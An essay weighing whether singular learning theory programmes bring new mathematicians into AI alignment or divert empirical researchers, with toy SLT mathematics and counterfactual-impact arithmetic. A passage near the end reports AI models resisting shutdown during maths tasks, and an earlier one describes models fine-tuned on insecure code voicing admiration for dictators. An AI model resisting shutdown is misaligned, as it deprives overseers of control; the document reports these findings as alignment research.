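# Mathematicians and physicists in AI alignment research: does singular learning theory add researchers or divert them?

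## The question and the research it concerns

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It deals with models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its proofs rest on algebraic geometry, which few people outside pure mathematics learn. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has applied SLT to AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. The group has founded organisations, run lecture courses and hired mathematicians and physicists. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this recruiting enlarges their field or mostly moves researchers around within it.

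Supporters argue that singular learning theory (SLT) may bring in researchers whom the alignment field could not have hired any other way, for work that hardly anyone else is doing. A tenured geometer, for example, would probably never apply for a job running experiments on chatbots, but might work on a problem in geometry that bears on AI safety. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 with SLT among its research lines, expects to attract first-rate theorists partly because alignment had no large organisation devoted to theory. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the big AI companies do hardly any theory.

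Critics argue that SLT draws on a scarce supply of researchers. They say that many people who can follow Watanabe's proofs can also write code, and that some had decided to work on AI safety before they heard of SLT. Without it, those people would have run experiments on AI models, which is where the critics expect progress to come from. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through crude hacks and intuition. The essay was criticising a different programme of mathematical alignment research, but its argument also applies to SLT. Experienced supervisors are scarce too, and Resolution itself concedes that it may worsen the shortage of senior researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

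SLT's scientific merit does not settle whether it brings in new people, though it does affect how valuable each recruit's contribution is. The theory could fail and still have introduced mathematicians to AI safety who then move on to something more useful. It could also succeed by absorbing people who would otherwise have run more valuable experiments.

### Alignment by experiment and by proof

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, and sets aside the question of which human. Alignment is one part of the wider field of AI safety.

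Most current alignment techniques work through training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, or a written set of principles. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain that two networks can score equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and the difference may only show up in situations the training data did not cover.

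Empirical safety work studies such problems mainly through experiments on existing models. For example, a researcher might take a freely available language model and train it further on computer code that contains security holes, with no comments marking them. She then asks the model questions unrelated to code and counts how many of the answers are malicious. In actual experiments, Irving told 80,000 Hours, models trained on such code began to express admiration for dictators. Next she adds comments that flag the holes, retrains the model, and checks whether the malicious answers stop. She would spend much of her time fixing bugs and waiting for processors.

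Alignment theorists work mainly with definitions, proofs and mathematical models. A theorist might spend a day on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. He writes down a model of two debaters with limited computing power and tries to prove that the honest one wins. He gets stuck on the case where the dishonest debater offers an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flaw. So he changes the definition of what a debater has to show and tries the proof again.

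Researchers call that sticking point obfuscated arguments, and Irving says that nobody has a good solution to it. Beth Barnes found it at OpenAI through an experiment rather than a proof. She had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Plenty of good work mixes the two styles, and the labels describe how a researcher spends most of their time.

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Irving argues that theory is useful because nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system, since none exists, but a mathematician can write down a model of one today. He thinks the companies neglect theory because decades of machine learning have rewarded experiment, and he allows that they may turn out to be right.

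Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues from the history of steam engines. Engineers improved them by tinkering until a boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated, and thermodynamics eventually explained what the engineers had been doing. The parallel is good, but it also supports practical safety work. By Hoogland's own account, the committee first recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests, while the theory took decades. Resolution thinks that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. On that timetable, practical measures look more urgent than theory, unless theory can develop much faster than it did in the nineteenth century.

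### Singular learning theory with two parameters

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the function fits the data. Ordinary statistical theory assumes that a change in the parameters always changes the function. Under that assumption, the loss near the best setting looks like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, one can double the weights going into certain kinds of artificial neuron and halve the weights coming out without changing the function.

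The smallest example has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the function

f(x) = a · b · x.

Suppose the true function is zero, so that the data are pure noise. The avoidable part of the loss is then proportional to a²b². It vanishes whenever *a* is zero, and also whenever *b* is zero. Drawn on a plane, the perfect settings form two straight lines that cross at the origin. Anywhere else on a line, there is one direction in which to move without changing the function. At the crossing there are two such directions, but moving in both at once does change it. The crossing is a singularity in the geometer's sense, a point where the curve has no single tangent. (Statisticians use the word more broadly. They call the whole model singular, because everywhere along both lines some small change in the parameters leaves the function as it was.)

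What does this do to learning? A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a spread of probability φ(w) over all parameter settings *w*, and revises it as data come in. After *n* examples, the weight of any region of settings is the integral over that region of exp(−n·L(w))·φ(w), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of that weight, so a region with lower free energy has a higher probability. Watanabe's central result, with smaller terms left out, is

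F_n ≈ n · L(w₀) + λ · log n.

Here w₀ is the best setting in the region, L(w₀) is its loss, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. For a regular model with *d* parameters, the textbook formula has d/2 in place of λ. In SLT, λ depends on the geometry around w₀ and can be far smaller than d/2. Researchers call λ measured near a particular trained model the local learning coefficient (LLC), and a lower LLC means a simpler model.

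Hoogland describes λ as a rate at which volume shrinks. The volume of settings near w₀ whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum scales like ε to the power λ. For a bowl in two dimensions, these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1, which equals d/2. In the example above, the settings near one of the lines form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. At the crossing the exponent is still ½, with an extra logarithmic factor that contributes to the smaller terms of the free energy. The two parameters therefore incur the same penalty as one parameter would in the textbook formula. With a thousand examples, that penalty is about 3.5, compared with the 6.9 that the formula gives for two parameters.

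Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to connect SLT with alignment, gives a rule of thumb for simple cases in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a point looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. A model with ten parameters whose loss involves only eight squares therefore has an LLC of 4, while the textbook value, half the number of parameters, would be 5.

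This matters for networks with billions of parameters. The classical formula penalises every parameter, so it predicts that such networks will fit their training data but fail on new data, which they mostly don't. That prediction no longer follows if λ replaces the parameter count.

The formula matters for alignment because it can assign more probability to a region containing a simple solution that misses what the designers wanted than to one containing a complicated solution that captures it. Suppose the complicated solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 5. The simple solution then holds the larger share of probability until n/log n reaches 500, at about 4,200 examples, after which the intended solution does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a basic mechanism by which training could settle on a dangerous simplification, even when the data single out the right behaviour.

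The theorem may not carry over to real networks, because it concerns Bayesian learning with ever more data, and developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of parameter values to reduce the loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite an experiment with transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) trained on a regression task. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then converged on a memorising solution with a higher one, which is the order the Bayesian theory predicts. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but raises a separate objection, that in models with very many parameters the approximation's error may be enormous at any realistic amount of data. The formula is exact in a limit that no real network reaches, so experiments have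 to establish how useful it is short of that limit.

This mathematics is familiar to algebraic geometers, who study the shapes on which polynomials equal zero. Crossings like the one above are among the oldest objects in their field. To find λ in harder cases, Watanabe uses resolution of singularities, a technique that changes coordinates until the loss near every point looks like a simple product of powers. (The toy example is already in that form.) The exponents, together with the way the change of coordinates distorts volume, then give λ. Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry and neighbouring subjects when he opened Watanabe's book, which he told AXRP "seemed designed to nerd-snipe" him, meaning to distract him with a puzzle he couldn't resist. Supporters see that appeal as the way the theory recruits researchers, while critics would point out that an irresistible puzzle may not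 be useful.

### Two kinds of interpretability

The main research programme in alignment to grow out of SLT is developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Murfet began with an analogy to developmental biology. Researchers save copies of a network at many points in its training, estimate the LLC of each, and look for stages. Murfet told AXRP that in language models of about three million parameters, his group found four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss alone. He did not claim then to know whether very large models develop the same way.

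Mechanistic interpretability is a separate and much larger field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. A typical project looks for a circuit, a small set of components that together perform some task, such as working out which person in a sentence is receiving something. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra and statistics that a good undergraduate in physics or computer science already knows. The engineering is more demanding, because researchers record the activity inside a large model, switch components off or swap them, and train sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express the activity as a small number of active features.

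A newcomer to SLT has harder mathematics to learn, including singularities and the theory of random processes, but still needs engineering skills. Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model by hand, so researchers estimate it with a program that moves randomly around the trained parameters and records how quickly the loss rises. Someone in developmental interpretability may therefore spend most of a week training and measuring models, much as an empirical safety researcher would. "Theorist" is thus a poor description of an SLT recruit's daily work, and the skills the two camps want overlap more than the dispute suggests.

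A handful of organisations do most of the recruiting and training in question:

- Timaeus is the nonprofit that pioneered the use of SLT in alignment. It has since merged with Resolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.
- Resolution, originally named Sequent, brings together researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Simplex studies what neural networks represent internally, using computational mechanics, a body of theory from physics.
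- Iliad runs conferences and training for researchers in mathematical alignment.
- Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, runs fellowships that bring people from other disciplines into AI safety.
- MATS places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, most of whom do empirical work.

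## How to count what a research programme adds and what it displaces

A research programme adds the work its recruits do and displaces the work they would otherwise have done. Its effect on AI safety is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe the displaced work directly. A small calculation helps to keep the two apart. Its numbers are illustrative, not survey data, and serve only to show which quantities matter and how much.

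### Who should do the theory, if anyone should

Suppose a mathematician can produce either 6 units of theory or 4 units of empirical safety work a year, while an engineer can produce either 1 unit of theory or 3 of empirical work. The mathematician is better at both, but she gives up only 0.67 units of empirical work for each unit of theory, whereas the engineer gives up 3. She therefore has a comparative advantage in theory.

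If a unit of theory is worth as much as a unit of empirical work, she should do theory and he should run experiments. If it is worth only half as much, her 6 units of theory are worth 3 units of empirical work. She could produce 4 by running experiments, so both should do empirical work.

| Who does what | Total if a theory unit is worth 1 | Total if it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician theory, engineer empirical | 9 | 6 |
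| Both empirical | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematician empirical, engineer theory | 5 | 4.5 |
| Both theory | 7 | 3.5 |

The geometer's comparative advantage is the same in both columns. It determines who should do the theory if somebody has to, but not whether anybody should. She gives up two thirds of a unit of empirical work for each unit of theory she produces, so theory is the better use of her time only if a unit of it is worth more than that. A geometer may therefore be far better suited to geometry than any engineer and still do more good by running experiments.

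80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a similar choice for two invented colleagues, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would achieve 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. Both should do outreach if there is room for two. But if each job has room for only one person, a second outreach worker adds nothing. Dave should then do research, even though he would achieve less there than in outreach, because together they would achieve 8 units (7 + 1), compared with 6 (2 + 4) if they swapped jobs.

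The mathematician and the engineer would do different work for the same reason if each kind of work had room for only one useful person. Even if theory counted for half as much, her theory and his experiments would total 6, and no other arrangement would exceed 4.5. AI safety is somewhere in between, since a second experimenter is far from useless but the hundredth probably adds less than the first. Irving has remarked that the big AI companies do hardly any theory, which is a reason to think that the first few theorists add a lot.

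Theory may also make experiments more valuable, for example by helping experimenters choose what to measure. 80,000 Hours models this dependence by multiplying the two outputs instead of adding them. The mathematician's theory and the engineer's experiments would then give 6 × 3 = 18, while two people doing the same job would produce nothing. This model is too extreme for AI safety, where experimenters have made a lot of progress without SLT.

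People often misjudge their comparative advantage. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* attributes this to inconsistent comparison groups. For example, a mathematician who compares herself with other geometers could easily conclude that her geometry is ordinary and her programming excellent, when the reverse is probably true among applicants for alignment jobs. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them, because the situations it fits are rare.

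### What the recruits would have done otherwise

Across a whole programme, a share *b* of recruits would otherwise have done empirical safety work. These are the displaced researchers. A share *c* would have built AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, and the rest would have worked outside AI, perhaps teaching geometry at a university. Both of these groups count as new entrants to AI safety.

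Let a year of SLT work be worth *s* and a year of empirical safety work *e*. Let *h* be the harm done by a year of capabilities work, and *m* the cost of mentoring a recruit for a year. The net gain per recruit per year is

s − b·e + c·h − m.

This example measures value in years of ordinary empirical work, so *e* = 1, and assumes *s* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 and *c* = 0. Ten recruits produce SLT work worth 5 and use mentoring worth 1, which leaves 4. Each displaced researcher among them subtracts 1. With three displaced researchers, the programme has a net gain of one year of empirical work, and with six it has a net loss of two. It has a net gain only if *b*, the share of recruits who are displaced, is below 0.4.

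The break-even value of *b* moves a good deal with the other assumptions:

| Value of a year of SLT work (*s*) | Break-even *b* if mentoring costs 0.1 | Break-even *b* if mentoring costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | always a loss |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | always a gain | always a gain |

Where the recruits came from affects the verdict only for intermediate estimates of *s*. The programme is a net gain regardless of their origins if a year of SLT is worth a year and a half of ordinary empirical work, and a net loss even with entirely new recruits if that year is worth less than the work lost to mentoring. Between those extremes, the best evidence on *b* is what recruits were doing, or planning to do, before they encountered SLT. The work lost to mentoring could well exceed 0.1, since 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes research management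 as a substantial bottleneck.

People who evaluate training programmes already do this kind of subtraction. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It counts research years, weighted by the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and several other factors. It defines a programme's benefit as the expected number of weighted years with the programme minus the expected number without it.

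In the introductory example, $200,000 pays for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work for 58 years, so the expected total is 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for all ten. In the example, they would work on topics irrelevant to AI safety without the programme, so *b*, the amount to subtract, is zero. If four of the ten would have done the same safety research anyway, the benefit would fall to about 7 research years.

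The full models estimate what participants would have done without the programme, and the results depend on that estimate. In these models, a summer course in machine-learning safety produces 19 weighted research years per million dollars, and undergraduate research stipends produce 340. The course scored lower mainly because it did little to change the relevance of its participants' later research. The analysis describes most of its inputs as first-pass guesses, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures.

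### Whether anyone fills the empty place

So far the formula has subtracted the full value of a displaced researcher's work from the programme's contribution. That would be right if her job at an empirical lab stayed empty. Philosophers and careers advisers use the term "replaceability" for the extent to which somebody else would do the work if you did not.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the standard example. Sophie, a charity worker, saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, when an SLT programme attracts a good experimenter, her lab loses only the difference between her contribution and the next candidate's. If that candidate is 80% as good, the lab loses 20% of her contribution rather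 than all of it.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that the simple comparison with the next candidate fails because replacements form a chain. If the new experimenter was already working on AI safety, he leaves a job that someone else may or may not fill. The field loses little if the chain ends with a capable person from outside AI safety, but it is one researcher short if the chain ends with a job that nobody fills, even if the first lab hired well.

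*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* follows the chain in the other direction. Someone who takes a job leaves the other applicants available, and one of them can take a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, one extra worker in a labour market creates roughly between zero and one extra jobs there. The figure is a half if employers and workers respond equally strongly to wages. It is close to zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as in medical training, and close to one in highly specialised work where employers struggle to find anyone suitable. Removing a worker should have roughly the opposite effect.

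Kuhn adds in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so losing someone leaves them with one person fewer. A commenter named Paul replied that the standard for "qualified" probably changes with the number of people in the sector, so when people leave, it falls and lets others in. Todd, another commenter, suggested that an extra worker typically adds 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

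To include this in the calculation, we multiply *e* by the share of the loss that replacements don't make up. If that share is a half, the programme breaks even at b = 0.8 instead of 0.4. If it is 0.2, the programme gains even when every recruit is a displaced researcher. Replaceability is therefore one of the best arguments for SLT, provided that the empirical side can find replacements. A fellowship with thirty places and three hundred good applicants would lose very little if one researcher left for SLT, while a lab that has spent a year looking for a particular kind of engineer would lose nearly all the value of that engineer's work.

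The value of the SLT work needs no such discount. The careers literature concerns one person deciding whether to take a job, whereas the question here is whether a programme should exist at all, and without it there would be no SLT posts for a replacement to fill. (The money for them would still exist, and a funder could spend it on something else.)

Replaceability also bears on *h*, the harm a recruit would have done by building AI capabilities. MacAskill argues that an engineer who turns down a job at a petrochemical company hardly changes its emissions, because the company hires someone else. On that view, *h* is close to zero. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes used similar reasoning as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It corrected this and apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), arguing that if half of a large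 harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. It also warned against treating a job's benefits as negligible on the same grounds, since employers often cannot find a suitable substitute.

People disagree about the sign of *h* as well as its size. It is negative for anyone who expects faster AI progress to do more good than harm. With c = 0.2, moving *h* from 1 to −1 lowers the break-even value of *b* from 0.6 to 0.2. Because the result depends so heavily on a contested number, c = 0 is a sensible starting point, although AI companies' interest in systems that prove theorems may be raising the true value of *c*.

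### What happens after the first year

Few people do the same work forever, so the count should also include later moves. The table compares five-year careers, with SLT work still worth half as much as empirical work. It leaves out mentoring and assumes that nobody replaces a displaced researcher.

| Recruit | Stays in SLT | Moves to empirical work after a year | Leaves AI safety after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
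| New entrant | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Displaced researcher | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

A new entrant who moves to empirical work after a year contributes half a unit in the first year and a full unit in each of the other four. A displaced researcher who returns after a year loses only half a unit. The programme therefore produces a net gain when *b* is below 0.5 if everyone stays in SLT, and when *b* is below 0.9 if everyone moves to empirical work after a year. A critic who thinks SLT work has little value might still support an SLT programme if its mathematicians soon move to other AI safety work.

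The 4.5 is generous, though, because it counts the mathematician as an average experimenter from the first day after the move. *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"* (Picker, 2013) reports research which found that American mathematicians who changed topic took longer to produce their next paper than colleagues who did not. If the move delays the mathematician's work by half a year, the 4.5 becomes 4.

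Later work may also be worth less than work done now. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early researchers can shape a field while it is small. At that rate, the new entrant who moves is worth about 2.9 instead of 4.5. The displaced researcher's loss stays at 0.5 because it falls in the first year. The break-even share when everyone moves drops only from 0.9 to 0.85, so the conclusion holds even with a fairly steep discount.

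Dividing researchers into new and displaced is too simple, because many people would have entered the field anyway, only later. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), quotes one person who credits a grant and a fellowship with an early start in AI governance but would probably have got there eventually.

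Suppose a year of empirical safety work is worth 1 unit and a year of work on singular learning theory (SLT) is worth 0.5. A mathematician who would have started empirical work two years from now without the programme would have contributed 3 units over the next five years. If the programme recruits her today and she stays in SLT, she contributes 2.5 units and the field loses 0.5. If she moves to empirical work after a year, she contributes 4.5 units and the field gains 1.5.

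The same essay makes a general case for recruiting, which its author calls the multiplier argument. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on such persuasion being feasible, and the essay gives survey data on this. In 2023 the funder's staff asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent listed among their top four influences a programme or organisation that the team was funding.

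That is decent evidence that programmes influence careers. It is weaker evidence about what people would have done otherwise, because someone can name an influence that only confirmed a decision they had already half made. A survey of people in or near the field also could not count anyone whom a programme had put off the field.

### The next recruit and the average one

A funder deciding whether to enlarge a programme needs to know how much the next recruits would contribute, which may differ from what earlier ones did. If the first five people in an SLT group each do work worth 0.8 a year and the next five each do work worth 0.2, the average is 0.5, which gives the same break-even share of 0.4 as before. But for the second five alone, the break-even share is only 0.1 after allowing for mentoring. The group could therefore be well worth funding at five people but not worth expanding to ten.

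The same caution applies to *e*, which should measure the value of one more experimenter's work in a field that already has many. That value is probably below the average. Supporters of SLT can fairly make this point, as long as they apply the same test to the tenth or fiftieth SLT researcher.

Crowding has happened in mathematics before. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used publication records to trace what happened to American mathematicians. Those whose research overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' work roughly made up for the loss, but there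 was no evidence that they had greatly increased total output.

The likely reason is that university posts and readers' attention were limited. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), the same two economists found that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received many émigrés, and that diminishing returns outweighed any benefit from brilliant new colleagues.

The parallel is loose, because AI safety can probably create new jobs more easily than American mathematics departments could in the 1990s. But it shows that the formula omits one kind of loss. The share *b* covers only people the programme recruits. If SLT hires use up a fixed budget, they may also keep out an experimenter who never considered SLT.

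Averages can also conceal rare, very large contributions. If 49 recruits in 50 do SLT work worth 0.2 a year and the fiftieth does work worth 15, the average is about 0.5. But a programme with twenty recruits has a two-in-three chance of including no such person, and an evaluator would then estimate *s* at 0.2. A few disappointing years would therefore prove little. But those years would look the same if the exceptional recruit did not exist, so critics can fairly ask supporters what result would change their minds.

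Experimenters' contributions may be just as uneven. In that case, displacing one future star could cost more than the rest of the programme produces.

The weight given to senior people is also a guess, and it can change the result greatly. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts a professor as ten research scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. With those weights, one geometry professor who moved into alignment would count as much as a hundred doctoral students.

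### Spreading researchers across agendas

The formula values each recruit separately, but a field may benefit from several approaches in case its favourite fails (the portfolio argument). Suppose empirical work has a 60% chance of solving some alignment problem, SLT has a 1% chance, and one success is enough. Ten more researchers could raise the first figure to 61% or the second to 4%.

SLT's extra three points help only in the 40% of cases where empirical work fails, so they add 1.2 points to the overall chance of success. The extra point for empirical work adds just under one point. The ten researchers should therefore go to SLT, although it remains much less likely to succeed than empirical work.

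This assumes that the two approaches fail independently. If both failed for the same reason, for example because neither group could get access to the most advanced models, spreading researchers across them would achieve less. A critic of SLT would also dispute the three points themselves. Supporters of any neglected agenda can make the same case, so the argument supports some variety in research but not SLT in particular.

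*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* accepts that a programme with a poor score may still deserve a place in a portfolio, but how large a share it should get is harder to say. 80,000 Hours says that a community would ideally match all its people to all its important roles at once, but that this is impossible in practice because nobody knows the best allocation and not everyone would be willing to move.

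The portfolio argument is strongest for the first few researchers. If a second group of ten could raise SLT's chance of success only from 4% to 5%, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and they would do more good running experiments.

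## What mathematicians and physicists are good at, and what changing field costs them

The comparison of ten more SLT researchers with ten more experimenters assumed that the same ten people could do either job. But researchers train for years in one kind of work, and they lose time and standing when they switch to another.

### What each background trains people to do

Mathematicians learn to choose definitions carefully, because a slightly wrong one can make a theorem false or useless. They also look for invariants, quantities that stay the same however one describes an object. The LLC is an invariant, unlike the number of parameters. Take f(x) = a · b · x again, with a true function of zero. Rewriting it as f(x) = c · x halves the parameter count but leaves the learning coefficient at ½, as it should, since both versions can represent the same functions.

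Mathematicians also practise finding the step where a persuasive argument fails. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have used a preference for short computer programs to reason about which kinds of network training might favour, and some of the possible consequences are alarming. Murfet objected to one step, telling AXRP in 2024 that a Bayesian learner does not simply prefer the shortest description. In a setting built from Turing machines (idealised computers), it also prefers programs that still work when something goes slightly wrong. Short instructions are no good, he pointed out, if they are too fragile to carry out. He accepted that the worry might still be justified, but not by that argument.

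Physicists are used to solving a simplified problem exactly and then correcting for what they left out. Some deep-learning theorists work this way, starting with infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics is manageable, and adding corrections for finite width using methods that resemble quantum field theory. Murfet thinks the study of the infinite-width limit at the start of training is probably the main success of deep-learning theory, because it helps developers choose learning rates and other settings. He is more doubtful about what it implies for the rest of training. Physicists also tend to be comfortable with scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance improves with more data or parameters, and which people found by measurement long before anyone could derive them.

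Machine-learning engineers are good at getting large experiments to run, working out why they failed, and running them again quickly. Knowing geometry doesn't help much with keeping very large experiments running, and some interpretability research requires them. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that his team's sparse autoencoders for a single family of models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3.

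Experimenters detect false arguments too. Nanda's example is a well-known paper that appeared to edit a language model's memory so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But if someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the altered model also answers Rome. A well-chosen question was enough to show, without a proof, that the edit had added a new fact that overrode the old one instead of replacing it.

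### Measuring the LLC through a training run

A single project shows how these skills fit together. Suppose a team wants to track the LLC of a small language model during training. At each saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, the team computes

λ̂ = nβ · (average L(w) − L(w*)).

Here w* is the checkpoint's parameters, *n* is the number of training examples, and the average is over the settings *w* that a sampling program visits nearby. The inverse temperature β controls how far the samples get from the checkpoint, and researchers commonly set it to 1/log n. With a thousand examples, nβ is about 145. If the loss at the sampled settings averages 0.02 more than at the checkpoint, the estimated LLC is 2.9.

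Justifying the formula is a job for a mathematician, though the simplest case is easy to check. If the loss is a sum of eight squares, each square adds 1/(2nβ) to the average on a well-behaved sample, for a total of 8/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 4, half the number of squares, as the theory requires. The inverse temperature β cancels here, but an experimenter who wants to change it for a real network needs to know whether doing so is valid. Murfet told AXRP that it is, and that rather few people can read the theory well enough to tell.

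Working on the sampler takes a different specialist. In the older theory, working out the coefficient of one model took serious algebraic geometry and could occupy a doctoral student. Murfet was "extremely pessimistic" about ever doing it for networks with a hundred million parameters. His colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau then tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data and adds random noise at every step. Murfet doubts anyone will ever sample a large network's probabilities faithfully, but the LLC may depend on coarse features that even a crude sampler picks up.

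Researchers still didn't understand in 2024 why the method works as well as it does, and Murfet presented this as an open problem at a conference on deep-learning theory. He thought Bayesian statisticians and people who build probabilistic programming tools had the relevant expertise. Some physicists would have a head start, because Langevin dynamics began as a description of particles jostling in a fluid. An algebraic geometer would have to learn the subject from scratch.

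Calibration means testing the estimates on the few models whose true LLC is known. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived exact values for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. Zach Furman and Lau compared their estimates with her values in networks of up to a hundred million parameters and found them fairly accurate. This step required a difficult proof and competent large-scale computing. The calibration is still incomplete, because deep linear networks are simpler than language models in ways that matter here. For language models, Murfet trusts changes in the estimated LLC more than its absolute value, which he thinks is probably wrong.

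After that, the team is limited by computing power and the engineering that goes with it. If the team saves 100 checkpoints and runs four 500-step samplers at each, it needs 200,000 steps. It may also want a separate LLC for each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Murfet's group does this by freezing all the other parameters and treating the head as a separate model. For sixteen heads, that takes 3.2 million steps, and a badly chosen step size could spoil all of them.

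Interpreting the results takes another kind of knowledge. To a physicist, a sudden change in the LLC looks like a phase transition, such as water freezing. But a large model learns many things at once. In Murfet's example, a network keeps memorising the names of American presidents while an unrelated structure forms elsewhere, so its overall loss falls smoothly and doesn't reveal the change. If the LLC of one head jumps, the team still has to find out what that head has learned, using the ordinary methods of mechanistic interpretability.

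So justifying the estimator requires a geometer, as does part of the calibration, but much of the remaining work suits a statistician or an engineer. Still, Murfet reported in 2024 that among the people interested in developmental interpretability, far more had machine-learning backgrounds than had enough mathematics to use more of Watanabe's theory. This is evidence that mathematicians were scarce within SLT, but not that AI safety as a whole was short of them.

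### How much mathematics interpretability needs

Nanda advises newcomers to learn by doing. He tells them not to read twenty papers before starting, and to begin with projects of about two weeks that they can abandon without regret. Wiblin's summary is that the work requires basic linear algebra and good intuition, but not the skills of a Mathematical Olympiad contestant. Nanda compares the field to biology, which has few elegant laws but has been extremely productive.

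His team's results support him. Some AI models had resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that letting themselves be shut down mattered more, they stopped resisting. Other experiments tested linear probes, which look for a single direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept such as harmfulness. The probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods.

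Some evidence suggests that more care would help, though. *Toy Model of Universality*, a paper Nanda co-wrote, studied how small networks learn the operations of group theory, a branch of pure mathematics. He says it needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors, and that he is still not entirely sure the second of them is right. A mathematician might have caught some of the mistakes earlier, but another round of experiments might equally have caught them.

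Murfet comes closest to disagreeing. He said on the AXRP podcast that progress in AI capabilities has needed essentially no theory, and he suspects that this success has misled people about alignment. He thinks deep learning worked because it was in some sense easy and required little theoretical understanding compared with the deeper parts of mathematics and physics. Alignment may be a different kind of problem, he thinks, where progress stalls until somebody develops the theory. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted this explanation because he thought many optimists were relying on the idea that the key to alignment lies in the data, not on confidence in their own cleverness. Murfet also said he would change his mind if experiments made real progress on the central problems while capabilities stalled.

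Nanda is mostly describing what one person needs to be useful within a few months, while Murfet is mostly describing what the whole field may eventually lack. Nanda is very likely right that a newcomer doesn't need much mathematics to be useful that soon. If both are right, AI safety needs some specialists in theory, but a mathematician who would be equally happy in mechanistic interpretability doesn't need SLT to get started.

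### What it takes to redirect a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH sometimes sets aside two or three million dollars for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes his comparison of applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

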